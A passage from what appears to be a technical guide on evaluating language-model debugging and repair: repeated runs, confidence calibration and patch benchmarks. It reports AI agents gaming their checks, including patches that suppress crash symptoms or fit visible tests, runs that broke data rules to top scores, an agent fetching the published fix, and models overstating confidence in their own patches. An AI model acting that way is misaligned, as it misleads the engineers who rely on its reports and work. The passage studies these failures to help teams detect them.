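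Siddiq and colleagues found persistent gaps, with modest improvement in recent years. Many conferences award badges to papers whose authors submit their code and data for inspection, but a badge often showed only that the materials existed, not that they would run. A team considering a published success rate should therefore check whether the paper gives the exact model, settings and number of runs. Even then, a small trial on the team's own code will usually be more relevant.

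### At least one right answer, or all of them

Two measures summarise repeated runs. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs is right. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k are. If each run is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model is right 90% of the time and runs five times independently, the chance that at least one run is right (pass@5) is 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999%, and the chance that all five are right (pass^5) is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

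The 99.999% figure is relevant when there is a reliable way to pick out the right answer. If five runs suggest causes for the early shut-off and an engineer tests each one by replaying the field log, only one of them needs to be right. The same is true of five patches if the checks can tell a correct patch from one that only looks correct. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, 10 of the 312 runs broke the rules on how the program could use its data, and those 10 included the seven highest scores, so picking the top score would have meant picking a run that broke the rules. After the researchers rejected such runs, keeping the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program than a single attempt.

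The 59% figure matters when the team relies on every answer. If the model's verdict replaces a code review at each of five releases, it has to be right all five times. With these numbers, it would be wrong at least once in about 41% of such sequences.

If each run is right 90% of the time and the runs are independent, at least three out of five would be right 99.1% of the time. Taking a majority vote therefore looks like an easy way to raise accuracy from 90% to 99% without a test.

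In practice, nobody knows p exactly. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate both measures from m recorded runs of a task, c of which succeeded:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. If nine of ten runs succeeded, every group of five contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 100%. Half of the groups exclude the failed run, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50%. Ten runs can establish little about rare failures, so the 100% estimate does not guarantee that any five runs will include a success.

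### When every run makes the same mistake

The formulas with p assume that runs fail independently, but real runs don't. With one of the agent programs, the model Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of Bjarnason and colleagues' tasks. The last column of the table shows what the results would have been if runs were independent and each had a 63.5% chance of solving any given task.

| | Measured | If runs were independent |
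|---|---|---|
| At least one of five runs succeeds | 76.2% | 99.4% |
| All five runs succeed | 49.1% | 10.3% |

Devstral-2 solved about half of the tasks every time, failed about a quarter every time, and had mixed results on the rest. In Er and colleagues' older experiment, one graph program, `shortest_path_length_test`, was wrong in all nine recorded runs. Repetition can't help with faults like that. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimates an upper limit on the gain from repeated runs for a set of programming problems. It attributes the small role of chance there partly to problems that were nearly always solved or nearly always failed. Repeated runs would have more potential to improve results on a set with more problems of medium difficulty.

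Matching answers are stronger evidence when the runs' errors are independent. Suppose that whenever the 90% model is wrong about a fault, it gives the same wrong answer. If the runs are independent, five matching answers are wrong only about once in 59,000 cases. But if the model is always right on nine faults out of ten and always wrong on the tenth, its average accuracy is still 90%, while the five answers match every time and are wrong in one case out of ten. A majority vote is then also right 90% of the time, not the 99.1% calculated for independent runs. An engineer cannot tell from five matching answers alone which situation applies.

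Shared mistakes often come from shared input, such as a misleading comment or a missing requirement. Five runs are therefore more useful if they differ in what they depend on. One can leave out the comments, another can start from the requirement without the bug report, and a third can replay the log before reading any code. Agreement across these runs is stronger evidence because one misleading comment can't explain all of it. Using a second provider's model also helps, but different models' errors are correlated, which limits the benefit.

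### A procedure for repeated runs

If an engineer can test the model's hypothesis within minutes, it is enough to ask once and repeat the question only if the test refutes the answer. Where testing is slow or impossible, five to ten runs are a reasonable start. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 each question ten times in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*. An answer that turns up in a fifth of all runs has a 67% chance of appearing at least once in five runs and an 89% chance in ten. If the model's verdict will replace a verification step, no number of repeats is enough, because every run could make the same error. Relying on such a verdict requires testing the model on many different known faults, and 300 runs on one fault do not count as 300 trials.

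Each run should start in a new session with a clean copy of the code, so that no agent sees an earlier answer or edits files that another has changed. At least two or three runs should use identical input, to show how much the model's answers vary on their own. The other runs can vary the wording and the evidence.

The engineer should then compare what the answers imply. For diagnoses, this means comparing the fault locations and the predicted program states. For patches, it means comparing how the program behaves on the same inputs, including unusual ones. Suppose one run repairs the motor controller by adding `else over_count = 0;` after the increment, and another adds `if (current <= 40.0) over_count = 0;`. The two patches behave identically for every ordinary reading. But if a broken sensor returns "not a number", both comparisons with 40 are false, so the first patch resets the counter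 and the second leaves it unchanged.

The team should save every answer, including those it rejects, because it may never be able to generate them again. The record also needs the date, the exact model name, the reasoning effort and other settings, the full prompt, the files supplied, and an agent's log of commands and results. Without the rejected answers, a later reader can't tell whether the accepted diagnosis came up in five runs out of five or one out of ten. (The share of runs that agree can also serve as a rough confidence score.)

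When answers conflict, the team should look for an observation that distinguishes between them rather than take a vote. If three runs point to the sensor and two to the missing reset, replaying the field log will show whether the program mishandles the recorded readings. In this case it does, so the minority is right. If the conflict comes from a gap in the requirement, as with the broken sensor, more runs won't resolve it. Someone responsible for the product has to decide what the controller should do with an invalid reading, write that down and add a test for it. If no observation can distinguish between the answers, the team should keep them all on the list of possible causes and leave the report open.

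## Weighing the model's stated confidence

If an engineer asks a model how sure it is that a missing reset explains the motor controller's early trips, it will give a figure such as 95%. A team that can't check every diagnosis might use these figures to decide which ones to accept unchecked. That works only if diagnoses stated at 95% are right about 95% of the time. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. In most measurements so far, models' stated confidence has been too high.

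### A worked example

Suppose a team has recorded 100 of a model's diagnoses with their stated confidence, and later established which were right.

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.15 |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|

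Here N is the number of diagnoses, n_b is the number in group b, acc_b is the share of that group's diagnoses that are right, and conf_b is their average stated confidence. For the table, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Real models output many different confidence figures, so researchers first sort them into ranges, such as 90% to 100%.

If the team skipped the review of any diagnosis stated at 90% confidence or more, it would expect about 3 of those 60 diagnoses to be wrong, but 12 are, almost half of the model's 26 mistakes. With a threshold of 70%, all 26 mistakes would go unreviewed, although the team would expect only 15 from the stated confidence. No threshold can bring the error rate among unreviewed diagnoses down to 5%, because even those stated at 90% or more are wrong 20% of the time.

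Selective answering means accepting answers above a confidence threshold and withholding the rest. The share of cases that get an answer and the error rate among those answers together show how well it works. In the example, withholding 40 of the 100 diagnoses lowers the error rate only from 26% to 20%.

The team could correct the calibration by reading "95%" as 80% and "70%" as 65%. The ECE on these records would then be zero, but the confidence figures would still separate right diagnoses from wrong ones poorly. A common measure of this separation is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none. Here it is 0.59, with or without the correction.

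A model that gave every diagnosis 74% confidence would also have an ECE of zero here, but it wouldn't help the team choose between diagnoses. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, call this bucket collapse. They therefore also use the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The skill score compares a model's Brier score with the score from always stating the average success rate. It is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one that only matches that baseline. The model in the example scores −0.05, so the team would do slightly better to ignore its figures and assume 74% throughout. Correcting the calibration raises the skill score to only 0.03.

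### Where a confidence figure can come from

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. The model generates this figure as text, like the rest of its answer, and it may not reflect how often the model has been right.

A team can also use the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens, if the provider releases them. A low probability may reflect doubt about the fault, or just several equally good ways to word the same diagnosis. The team can avoid this problem by running the model several times and checking whether the runs agree on the fault's location, regardless of wording. This takes several times as much computation and fails when the runs share an error. A second model can also judge the first one's answer.

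Gros and Devanbu compared the first three sources on code that GPT-4o and a small open model had written for 1,775 programming problems. GPT-4o solved 46% of them. For each failed program, stronger models looked for the smallest change that would make it pass its tests, and the lines affected by that change counted as wrong. Each method estimated the probability that each line was right. To measure agreement, the researchers generated five more solutions and checked how much of each line reappeared in them. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts wrong lines from a language model's internal representation of the code.

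The table shows results for GPT-4o. "Corrected" means the researchers rescaled the figures using examples with known answers. HumanEval+ contains short exercises, and RepoCod contains functions from real projects.

| Source of the figure | ECE, uncorrected | AUROC | Corrected skill, all problems | HumanEval+ only | RepoCod only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
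| Agreement with five more solutions | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| The model's own figure for each line | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| Probe on a small model | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Before correction, the first three sources had negative skill scores, so they did worse than quoting the average. After correction, the best source depended on the code. The model's own figures were very informative on short exercises and almost worthless on real projects, while agreement between solutions showed the opposite pattern. The HumanEval+ column is based on only 24 faulty programs. The probe did best overall, but it did much worse when the researchers tested it on each collection after training it only on the other three.

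*Beyond Confidence* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for code models more generally. It found no measure that was consistently reliable across tasks and models, and warns that a signal can be useful for ranking answers but unsafe to treat as a probability.

The RepoCod results are the closest to a team's situation, even though GPT-4o is an old model and finding weak lines in newly written code is not quite the same as debugging a product. They suggest giving more weight to agreement between runs than to the model's stated confidence.

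### AutoFL's agreement score and its explanations

AutoFL, the localisation tool on which AutoCrashFL is based, gets its confidence from repeated runs. Kang, An and Yoo (2023), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of LLM-Based Explainable Fault Localization*, tested it on 798 real faults from 21 open-source Java and Python projects, with five runs of GPT-3.5 per fault. In each run, AutoFL splits one point equally among the functions it names, as AutoCrashFL does with files. A function's score is its average over all the runs. Suppose AutoFL names only the motor controller's counting function in two runs, both that function and the sensor driver in two more, and only the scheduler in the fifth. The counting function scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/5 = 0.6. This is the highest score, so it is also AutoFL's confidence.

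This confidence had a rank correlation of 0.57 with whether the first answer was correct on the Java faults and 0.52 on the Python faults, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is good enough to decide which diagnoses to look at first, but a diagnosis with a score of 0.6 isn't necessarily right 60% of the time, and AutoCrashFL's similar score was badly calibrated. Combining five runs also located more faults than a single run, and adding more runs helped little. But one run of the stronger GPT-4 could do better than five combined runs of GPT-3.5.

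Two of the researchers rated 300 of AutoFL's explanations, five for each of 60 faults. Only 20% accurately described the cause in detail, and 26% contained at least one false statement. The researchers called more than 40% bland, meaning they described the test and the code it ran without analysing the fault. For 57% of the faults, at least one of the five explanations was accurate, but a developer would still have had to work out which.

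Agreement between runs was only a limited guide to whether an explanation was reliable. The share of accurate explanations rose from 10% when this measure of confidence was below 0.25 to 34% when it was 0.75 or higher. The share containing a false statement also rose, from 24% to 31%. The most confident group had only 35 explanations, so that increase may be chance, but the results don't suggest that false statements were rarer when agreement was high.

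The researchers also watched 16 professional developers use the tool. Each had about an hour to debug two faults in pandas, a data-analysis library, with ten explanations per fault. Twelve wanted explanations alongside fault locations. Several liked having the error message put into plain language, and one said it "felt better" even if it took longer to read. Four found the suggestions to change the tests confusing, and two said that incomplete locations or fixes had wasted their time. Eleven thought ten explanations were too many. Seven read them from top to bottom, so they would have seen a wrong explanation first if it was at the top of the list.

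The interviews show what developers like, but not whether the explanations helped them, because no comparison group worked without explanations. The models AutoFL used are also very old. Current models would probably produce far fewer bland explanations, but more detailed ones may be harder to dismiss when they are wrong.

### Agents that predict their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked each of three models to estimate how likely a coding agent built on that same model was to succeed. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose fixes change 107 lines across four files on average. Each model gave one estimate before the agent started, based on the task description and the code. It gave another after the agent had finished, as a reviewer that saw the patch but couldn't run the tests. For a third estimate, the reviewer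 was told to search for bugs in the patch first.

| | Actual success | Predicted before starting | Predicted from the patch | Predicted after a bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The confidence figures also distinguished poorly between successes and failures. Predictions made from the patch had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. Predictions made before the task began were slightly better for all three models, at 0.53 to 0.64, even though they were based on less information. With 100 tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

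Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, before work began on a change to the web browser qutebrowser, a model put the chance of success at 45% because the fix needed the exact name of an external setting and the model had no way to look it up. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

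The researchers also asked the agents for confidence estimates during their runs. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. It fell by about as much on the tasks the model went on to solve, so a team that stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped many that would have succeeded.

Searching for bugs reduced overconfidence for all three models. GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its stated confidence by about the same amount for good and bad patches, so subtracting a constant from its original figures would have worked as well. The other two lowered theirs more for bad patches, as a useful review should, but the difference was not statistically significant for either model. The search also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per task.

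Using a different provider's model as the judge did not eliminate overconfidence. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2 Codex put the average chance that a patch was correct at 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini put it at 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. All four estimates were too high. Before starting, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

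Newer models now outperform all three. If they solve more of these tasks, the gap between predicted and actual success will shrink even without better self-assessment. A model whose stated confidence is always 75% becomes well calibrated once it succeeds three times out of four, but users still can't tell from that figure which quarter of its answers is wrong.

Some researchers try to estimate the chance of success without relying on the model's stated confidence. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) trains a classifier on an agent's internal states to predict success on short programming, database and command-line tasks. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) uses a second, small model to assess each proposed action. If the estimated chance of success is too low, the agent must plan again, and after a set number of retries it abstains. "Success" in that work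 means that the code runs without raising an error, so the motor controller's faulty code would always count as a success.

### Withholding unlikely repairs at Google

Google pairs its filter for bug reports, which raised the success rate of single repair attempts from 11% to 21%, with a second filter that judges finished patches. The second filter first discards patches that break the build or existing tests. A model then reads the bug report and the original code and describes what a correct fix would have to do. Finally, the model compares the patch with that description and returns a yes or no, with a confidence score based on its token probabilities.

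Cambronero and colleagues tried the combination on 174 human-reported bugs, with 20 repair attempts for each. An attempt succeeded if it passed a test the agent had not seen.

| What developers would see | Bugs with a patch to review | Patches that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 174 | 11% |
| Only promising bug reports | 39 | 21% |
| … and only patches judged correct | 33 | 29% |
| … and only the top quarter by confidence | 25 | 35% |
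| … and only the top tenth by confidence | 12 | 53% |

Filtering the patches is a large improvement for a developer who would otherwise review about eight bad patches for every good one. But the strictest setting shows patches for only 12 bugs, although the agent solved 47 at least once in its 20 attempts. Nearly half of the remaining patches still fail, so the system can save reviewers time but can't replace them.

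The judge's confidence score was more useful than its yes-or-no answer. Without the filter for bug reports, keeping only the cases where the judge answered yes raised the success rate only from 14% to 16%, while keeping the tenth with the highest confidence scores raised it to 29%. The score is not a true probability, so Cambronero and colleagues set the cutoff by rank. This also makes the system less sensitive to a model update that shifts all the scores up or down.

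The judge approved more failing patches in another version, where it had no description of a correct fix and read the full record of the agent's work, including its stated reasoning. It approved 64% of them, compared with 28% in the version described above. Cambronero and colleagues changed two things at once, so the agent's reasoning may not be the only cause. But a team using a model as a judge can easily have it write down what a correct fix requires before it reads the agent's account.

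The judge added less when a good test was available. For 50 bugs with a test that reproduced the fault, half of the patches that passed the test were correct. Keeping only the tenth of these patches in which the judge was most confident raised the correct share to 62%. The judge brought no improvement for bugs caused by races between parallel activities. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that it accepts any patch that adds a lock, even one that blocks other work for too long.

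### How often current models guess

Models also differ in how readily they answer when they don't know. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, measures this with 3,000 open questions (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 25%.

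In October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had a rate of 59%, even though Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks it second for factual accuracy.

A model can know a lot and still have a high rate of wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in October, at 68%, and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones, per 100 questions) of 46. It therefore gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and declined or only partly answered about 10. By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Fable 5.1 knew more, but about 24% of its full answers were wrong, compared with about 7% of Carbon's. Which model is better depends on whether a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

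These questions, including the ones about software, test recall of facts, whereas a debugging agent can open the file or run the program. A model with a rate of 4% could still invent causes for faults, and one with a rate of 59% might be careful when it has a failing test to work with. The results do show that the tendency to guess varies widely between leading models, so a team shouldn't assume that a confidence threshold chosen for one model will suit another.

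### Explanations and evidence

A fluent explanation is persuasive partly because people usually have to understand something to explain it fluently. An engineer who can describe step by step how a counter reached 3 has probably traced the code. A language model can write an equally detailed explanation involving a noisy sensor without having traced anything, and the explanation may mention real variables and line numbers even when it is wrong. Reviewers tend to rely too much on such explanations.

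Models that judge explanations have the same weakness. Kang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the usefulness of AutoFL's explanations. Its ratings correlated at 0.38 with whether people had found an explanation accurate, but also at 0.33 with whether they had found it wrong. Explanation length had almost the same two correlations, so the model apparently gave more detailed explanations higher ratings.

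In a different check, the researchers had a model write tests based on each explanation, then ran them to see whether they failed or passed as intended. The results correlated weakly with accurate explanations (0.24) and hardly at all with wrong ones (0.04). It is harder to write a working test from a false explanation, even one that sounds right.

An observation therefore supports a diagnosis only if it would probably have been different had the diagnosis been wrong. For the motor controller, an engineer could feed in the made-up samples 60, 10, 60, 10 and 60 A. If the counter never resets, the motor will stop at the fifth sample. If the cause is sensor noise near the 40 A limit, the motor will keep running, because these readings are far from the limit and no sensor is involved. The engineer should ask the model for its prediction before running the test, since a model can explain any result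 afterwards.

A bug search can produce the same kind of evidence. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' cases, a reviewer was 85% confident in a one-line fix for the library catalogue OpenLibrary because the line resembled those around it. When told to look for problems, the reviewer found that a later function dropped the new field from the output and lowered its confidence to 25%, and the patch did fail. The lower figure alone would have been of little use, but an engineer could have checked the claim about the later function in a minute.

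Evidence that a model's stated confidence is reliable has to come from a record of its past answers. The team should save each confidence figure before anyone checks the diagnosis, and count unresolved cases separately from correct ones. By the 3/n rule for trials without a miss, the team needs about 60 correct diagnoses in a row, all stated at 95% confidence, to claim that such diagnoses are right at least 95% of the time. The record applies only to the same model, instructions and type of fault.

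The usefulness of a model's stated confidence also depends on what the team counted as correct when measuring calibration. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) points out that earlier calibration studies of generated code considered only whether the code worked. A model's confidence could be well calibrated for whether a repair passes its tests and still tell the team nothing about whether the repair opens a vulnerability.

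## Judging a proposed repair

Suppose two runs of a model have produced two different patches for the motor controller. One raises the limit:

```
if (current > 42.0)
    over_count = over_count + 1;
```

The other keeps the limit and adds a reset:

```
if (current > 40.0)
    over_count = over_count + 1;
else
    over_count = 0;
```

Both patches pass both tests. With the higher limit, the program ignores the 41 A samples in the field log, so the motor keeps running. It still shuts the motor off at the third 60 A sample. Neither test covers the inputs in the last two rows of the table.

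| Input (A) | Requirement | Original program | Limit of 42 A | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41, 39, 41, 39, 41 (field log) | keep running | stops at sample 5 | keeps running | keeps running |
| Sustained 60 | stop at sample 3 | stops at sample 3 | stops at sample 3 | stops at sample 3 |
| Sustained 41 | stop at sample 3 | stops at sample 3 | never stops | stops at sample 3 |
| 43, 39, 43, 39, 43 | keep running | stops at sample 5 | stops at sample 5 | keeps running |

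Only the reset is a correct patch. The higher limit leaves the fault in place, as the last row shows. It would also let a jammed motor drawing 41 A run until it overheats, whereas the original program would have stopped the motor.

### How plausible patches go wrong

Raising the limit is symptom suppression, because it removes the reported failure but the counter still never resets. The patch also fits the tests instead of the requirement. The tests require only that the program ignore 41 A and react to 60 A, so any limit from 41 A to just under 60 A passes. A model that adjusts the limit until the tests pass could as easily choose 59 A as 42 A.

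A partial repair removes the fault under some conditions and leaves it under others, like the colleague's reset that fires only below 39.5 A. It is easy to mistake for a correct patch because it is in the right place and makes the right kind of change.

Needless editing differs from all of these in that the result may be correct. A model could replace the counter with a list of the last three samples, rename the variables and reorganise the function. If it made no mistakes, the motor would behave as required, but the team would have to review and verify the whole rewrite when two added lines would have been enough. (The size of a patch says little about whether it is correct, though. The wrong patch here changes a single number, and the right one is longer.)

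### Stopping the crash and leaving the fault

Symptom suppression is easiest to measure in security bugs, because there is usually a known input that triggers a crash. The simplest way to grade a patch is to run that input again. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the crash in 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, an existing collection of vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs.

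In 81% of cases, the agent patched a function that was on the call stack when the program crashed. That is often the right place, but in 92 of the tasks the developers had fixed a function that was not on the stack. The agent still patched a function on the stack in 64% of those tasks.

One example is a bug in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. When a Ruby call has 15 or more arguments, the mruby compiler is supposed to pack them into an array, and the part of mruby that runs the compiled program relies on this. A wrong constant made the compiler skip the packing in one case, so the running program treated an ordinary argument as an array and read memory it should not have. The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An agent instead added code at the point of the crash to check that the argument was an array.

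The agent's check stops the reported crash, but other routines read their arguments the same way and can still crash. If the first argument is an array, the check passes and the program continues with the wrong arguments. In a safety-relevant product, this could be worse than the original crash, since somebody would at least notice a crash.

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to expose such patches. It has 213 tasks from 32 projects, all with faults outside the functions on the call stack. For each task, they prepared a reference patch by hand. They then used fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, to find other inputs that trigger the same fault and harmless inputs that the program should handle normally. A task counted as solved only if the agent's patch stopped every crash, gave the same output as the reference patch on the harmless inputs, and passed the project's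 own unit tests. The table shows results for four of the 11 agents and the average of all 11, in percent.

| Agent and model | Stops the original crash | Stops related crashes too | Keeps the intended behaviour | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 |
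| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 |
| Average of 11 agents | 83.1 | 65.9 | 63.4 | 45.3 |

If repairs had been judged by rerunning the original crash, GPT-5 would have ranked far above Gemini 3.5 Flash, although it solved slightly fewer tasks. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

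Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed the other checks. In 41 of them, it added a check to the code near the crash but missed other routes to the same fault. Some failed patches from other agents removed too much code. In nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, one agent prevented a buffer overflow by deleting the whole block that extracted information about encrypted connections.

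Shen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that lie away from the crash, so the 59% is not an estimate for vulnerabilities in general. It may also be slightly too high for the tasks they chose, because their manual review found that 7.1% of the accepted Codex patches left part of the fault in place.

### Tests that developers wrote for the real fix

Another way to judge a patch is to run the tests that the project's developers added when they fixed the same bug. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) does this for 112 past security bugs in 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust.

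One of the bugs was in PHP's `range()` function, which returns a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP wrongly treated the arguments as text. The developers corrected the check that determines the arguments' types. A more defensive patch would raise an error whenever either argument isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the defensive patch also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept. The developers' new test includes that call.

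The table gives the share of the 112 bugs for which each model's patch passed, in percent.

| Model | Crash gone | Existing tests | Developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8 | 94.6 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2 | 94.6 | 60.7 |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the crash failed the developers' tests. The existing tests barely distinguished good patches from bad, since nearly every patch passed them.

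From the oldest model to the newest in Le and colleagues' study, the share of repairs that passed the developers' tests rose by 17 percentage points, and the share that stopped the crash rose by 12.5. Le and colleagues conclude that newer models have got better at suppressing symptoms but only marginally better at satisfying the developers, and these figures don't support the second part. The gap between the two shares is still large, but it is narrowing because the share that passes the tests is rising faster.

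The developers' tests could also reject a reasonable patch, because they check for the maintainers' own choices, such as a particular error message. For PHP, the intended behaviour was already established, so the test is fair. A team with a written requirement should check the patch against that requirement first.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) relies on human judgement instead. The team, based at Georgia Tech, gave ten combinations of agent and model the same 63 crashes from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each agent had three attempts per crash and saw the errors from its failed attempts. The researchers reviewed all 630 patches by hand.

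An earlier study tested Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on these crashes in 2025 and found that it repaired 33 correctly. In early 2026, the best combinations correctly repaired about 45 and the weakest about 36. About 62% of the patches that passed every automatic check were correct in 2025, compared with about 80% for the best combinations in 2026. These figures imply that the number of patches passing the checks rose only from about 53 to about 56. A benchmark with only automatic checks would therefore have missed nearly all of the improvement, which came from more of the passing patches being correct.

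Team Atlanta also sorted the 145 patches that passed the checks but were wrong. Some patches had more than one problem.

| Problem | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changes or breaks normal behaviour | 55 |
| Treats the symptom and leaves the cause | 38 |
| Adds a check that is too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Relies on an unsuitable function or type | 15 |
| Uses the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed about whether it was wrong | 4 |

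In the most common case, the agent fixed the bug but damaged something else. Several agents correctly added a check for a missing value but made the function return early, which skipped the rest of its work. In a motor controller or an infusion pump, the skipped work might be the safety function. The most common mistake in PatchBench was instead a weak check near the crash, but the benchmark selected faults located away from the crash, which would make that mistake more likely. Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, so differences of a few patches between agents mean little.

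### Fitting a patch to its tests

Many bug reports come without a runnable test. Some repair systems generate one from the report, and some then refine the patch and the test together. If the generated test covers only part of the report, a patch may pass it without fixing the rest. Refining both can also produce a test that expects the wrong behaviour and a patch that passes it, as Cheng and colleagues saw with Google's repair agent.

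In two experiments by Le and colleagues, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.0 scored higher when given more information about how its patches would be checked. For the 62 bugs in Go projects, they ran the agent with and without a short program that triggered the crash. With the program, the number of patches that stopped the crash rose from 43 to 59, and the number that passed the developers' tests, which the agent never had, rose from 26 to 30. In the other experiment, they told the agent how to build and test the software. For the 25 bugs in C and C++ projects, patches that stopped the crash rose from 18 to 23, and patches that passed the developers' tests rose from 7 to 9. They ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

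The extra information was worth having, since results on the developers' tests didn't get worse in either case. But most of the gain was on the check the agent could see. A team can therefore show the agent some tests and withhold others. For the motor controller, the agent needs the field log to reproduce the failure. It doesn't need to see the sustained 41 A test, and it would find it much harder to fit a patch to a test it has never seen.

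An agent can also score highly because it found or remembered the published fix. In one of Le and colleagues' runs, Claude Code had access to web search and fetched the developers' fix within its first four actions. In another, it found an earlier related fix in the project's history and copied it almost line by line. An engineer would probably have looked there too, and this is fine in real work, but it makes the benchmark score a poor predictor of how well the agent would repair a fault that nobody has fixed yet.

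Blocking web access doesn't prevent a model from remembering a patch it saw in training. Shen and colleagues developed a similarity score for patches and found that, on average, 25% of three agents' patches for SEC-bench were nearly the same as the developers' historical ones. This doesn't prove that the models had memorised them, because there are only a few ways to write a missing bounds check. For PatchBench, the researchers therefore moved each fault into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code. The share of near-copies dropped almost to zero.

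### Rewriting more than the fault requires

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* measures needless editing by planting faults whose smallest repair is known. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), language models inserted one to four single-line faults into working programs, and nine models then had to repair the results. The benchmark has two measures besides the usual unit tests. Recall is the share of faults that the model repaired. Precision is the share of its edited lines that were needed:

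precision = (1/|Ê|) · Σ F(Ĉ_i) · |E_i|

|Ê| is the number of lines that the model edited, and |E_i| is the number that fault *i* requires. F(Ĉ_i) is 1 if the model's edits for fault *i* pass the tests when all the other faults have their known repairs, and 0 otherwise. If a model repairs a one-line fault by rewriting ten lines, its precision is 10%. The researchers also allowed two extra lines per fault, which could raise this to at most 30%.

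All nine models were told to keep their edits minimal. The table gives results, in percent, for five of them on the 5,751 programs with single-line faults.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Programs that pass the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8 | 81.4 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4 | 83.5 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 65.8 | 77.2 | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 45.0 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
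| GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7 | 71.7 | 76.1 |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed the tests most often but had one of the lowest precisions. Its recall was also lower than its test score, even though a program that passes all its tests should have no faults left. The model probably wrote a new solution, which works as a whole but has no single piece that fits back into the original program as a repair for one fault.

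Claude Code could run the tests and see the results, but this did not help, and its precision was only about 50%. The absolute figures make the models look somewhat worse than they were, because the researchers had removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly. The models are also old by now, but with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on longer faults and real projects, the models with the best test scores still weren't the most precise.

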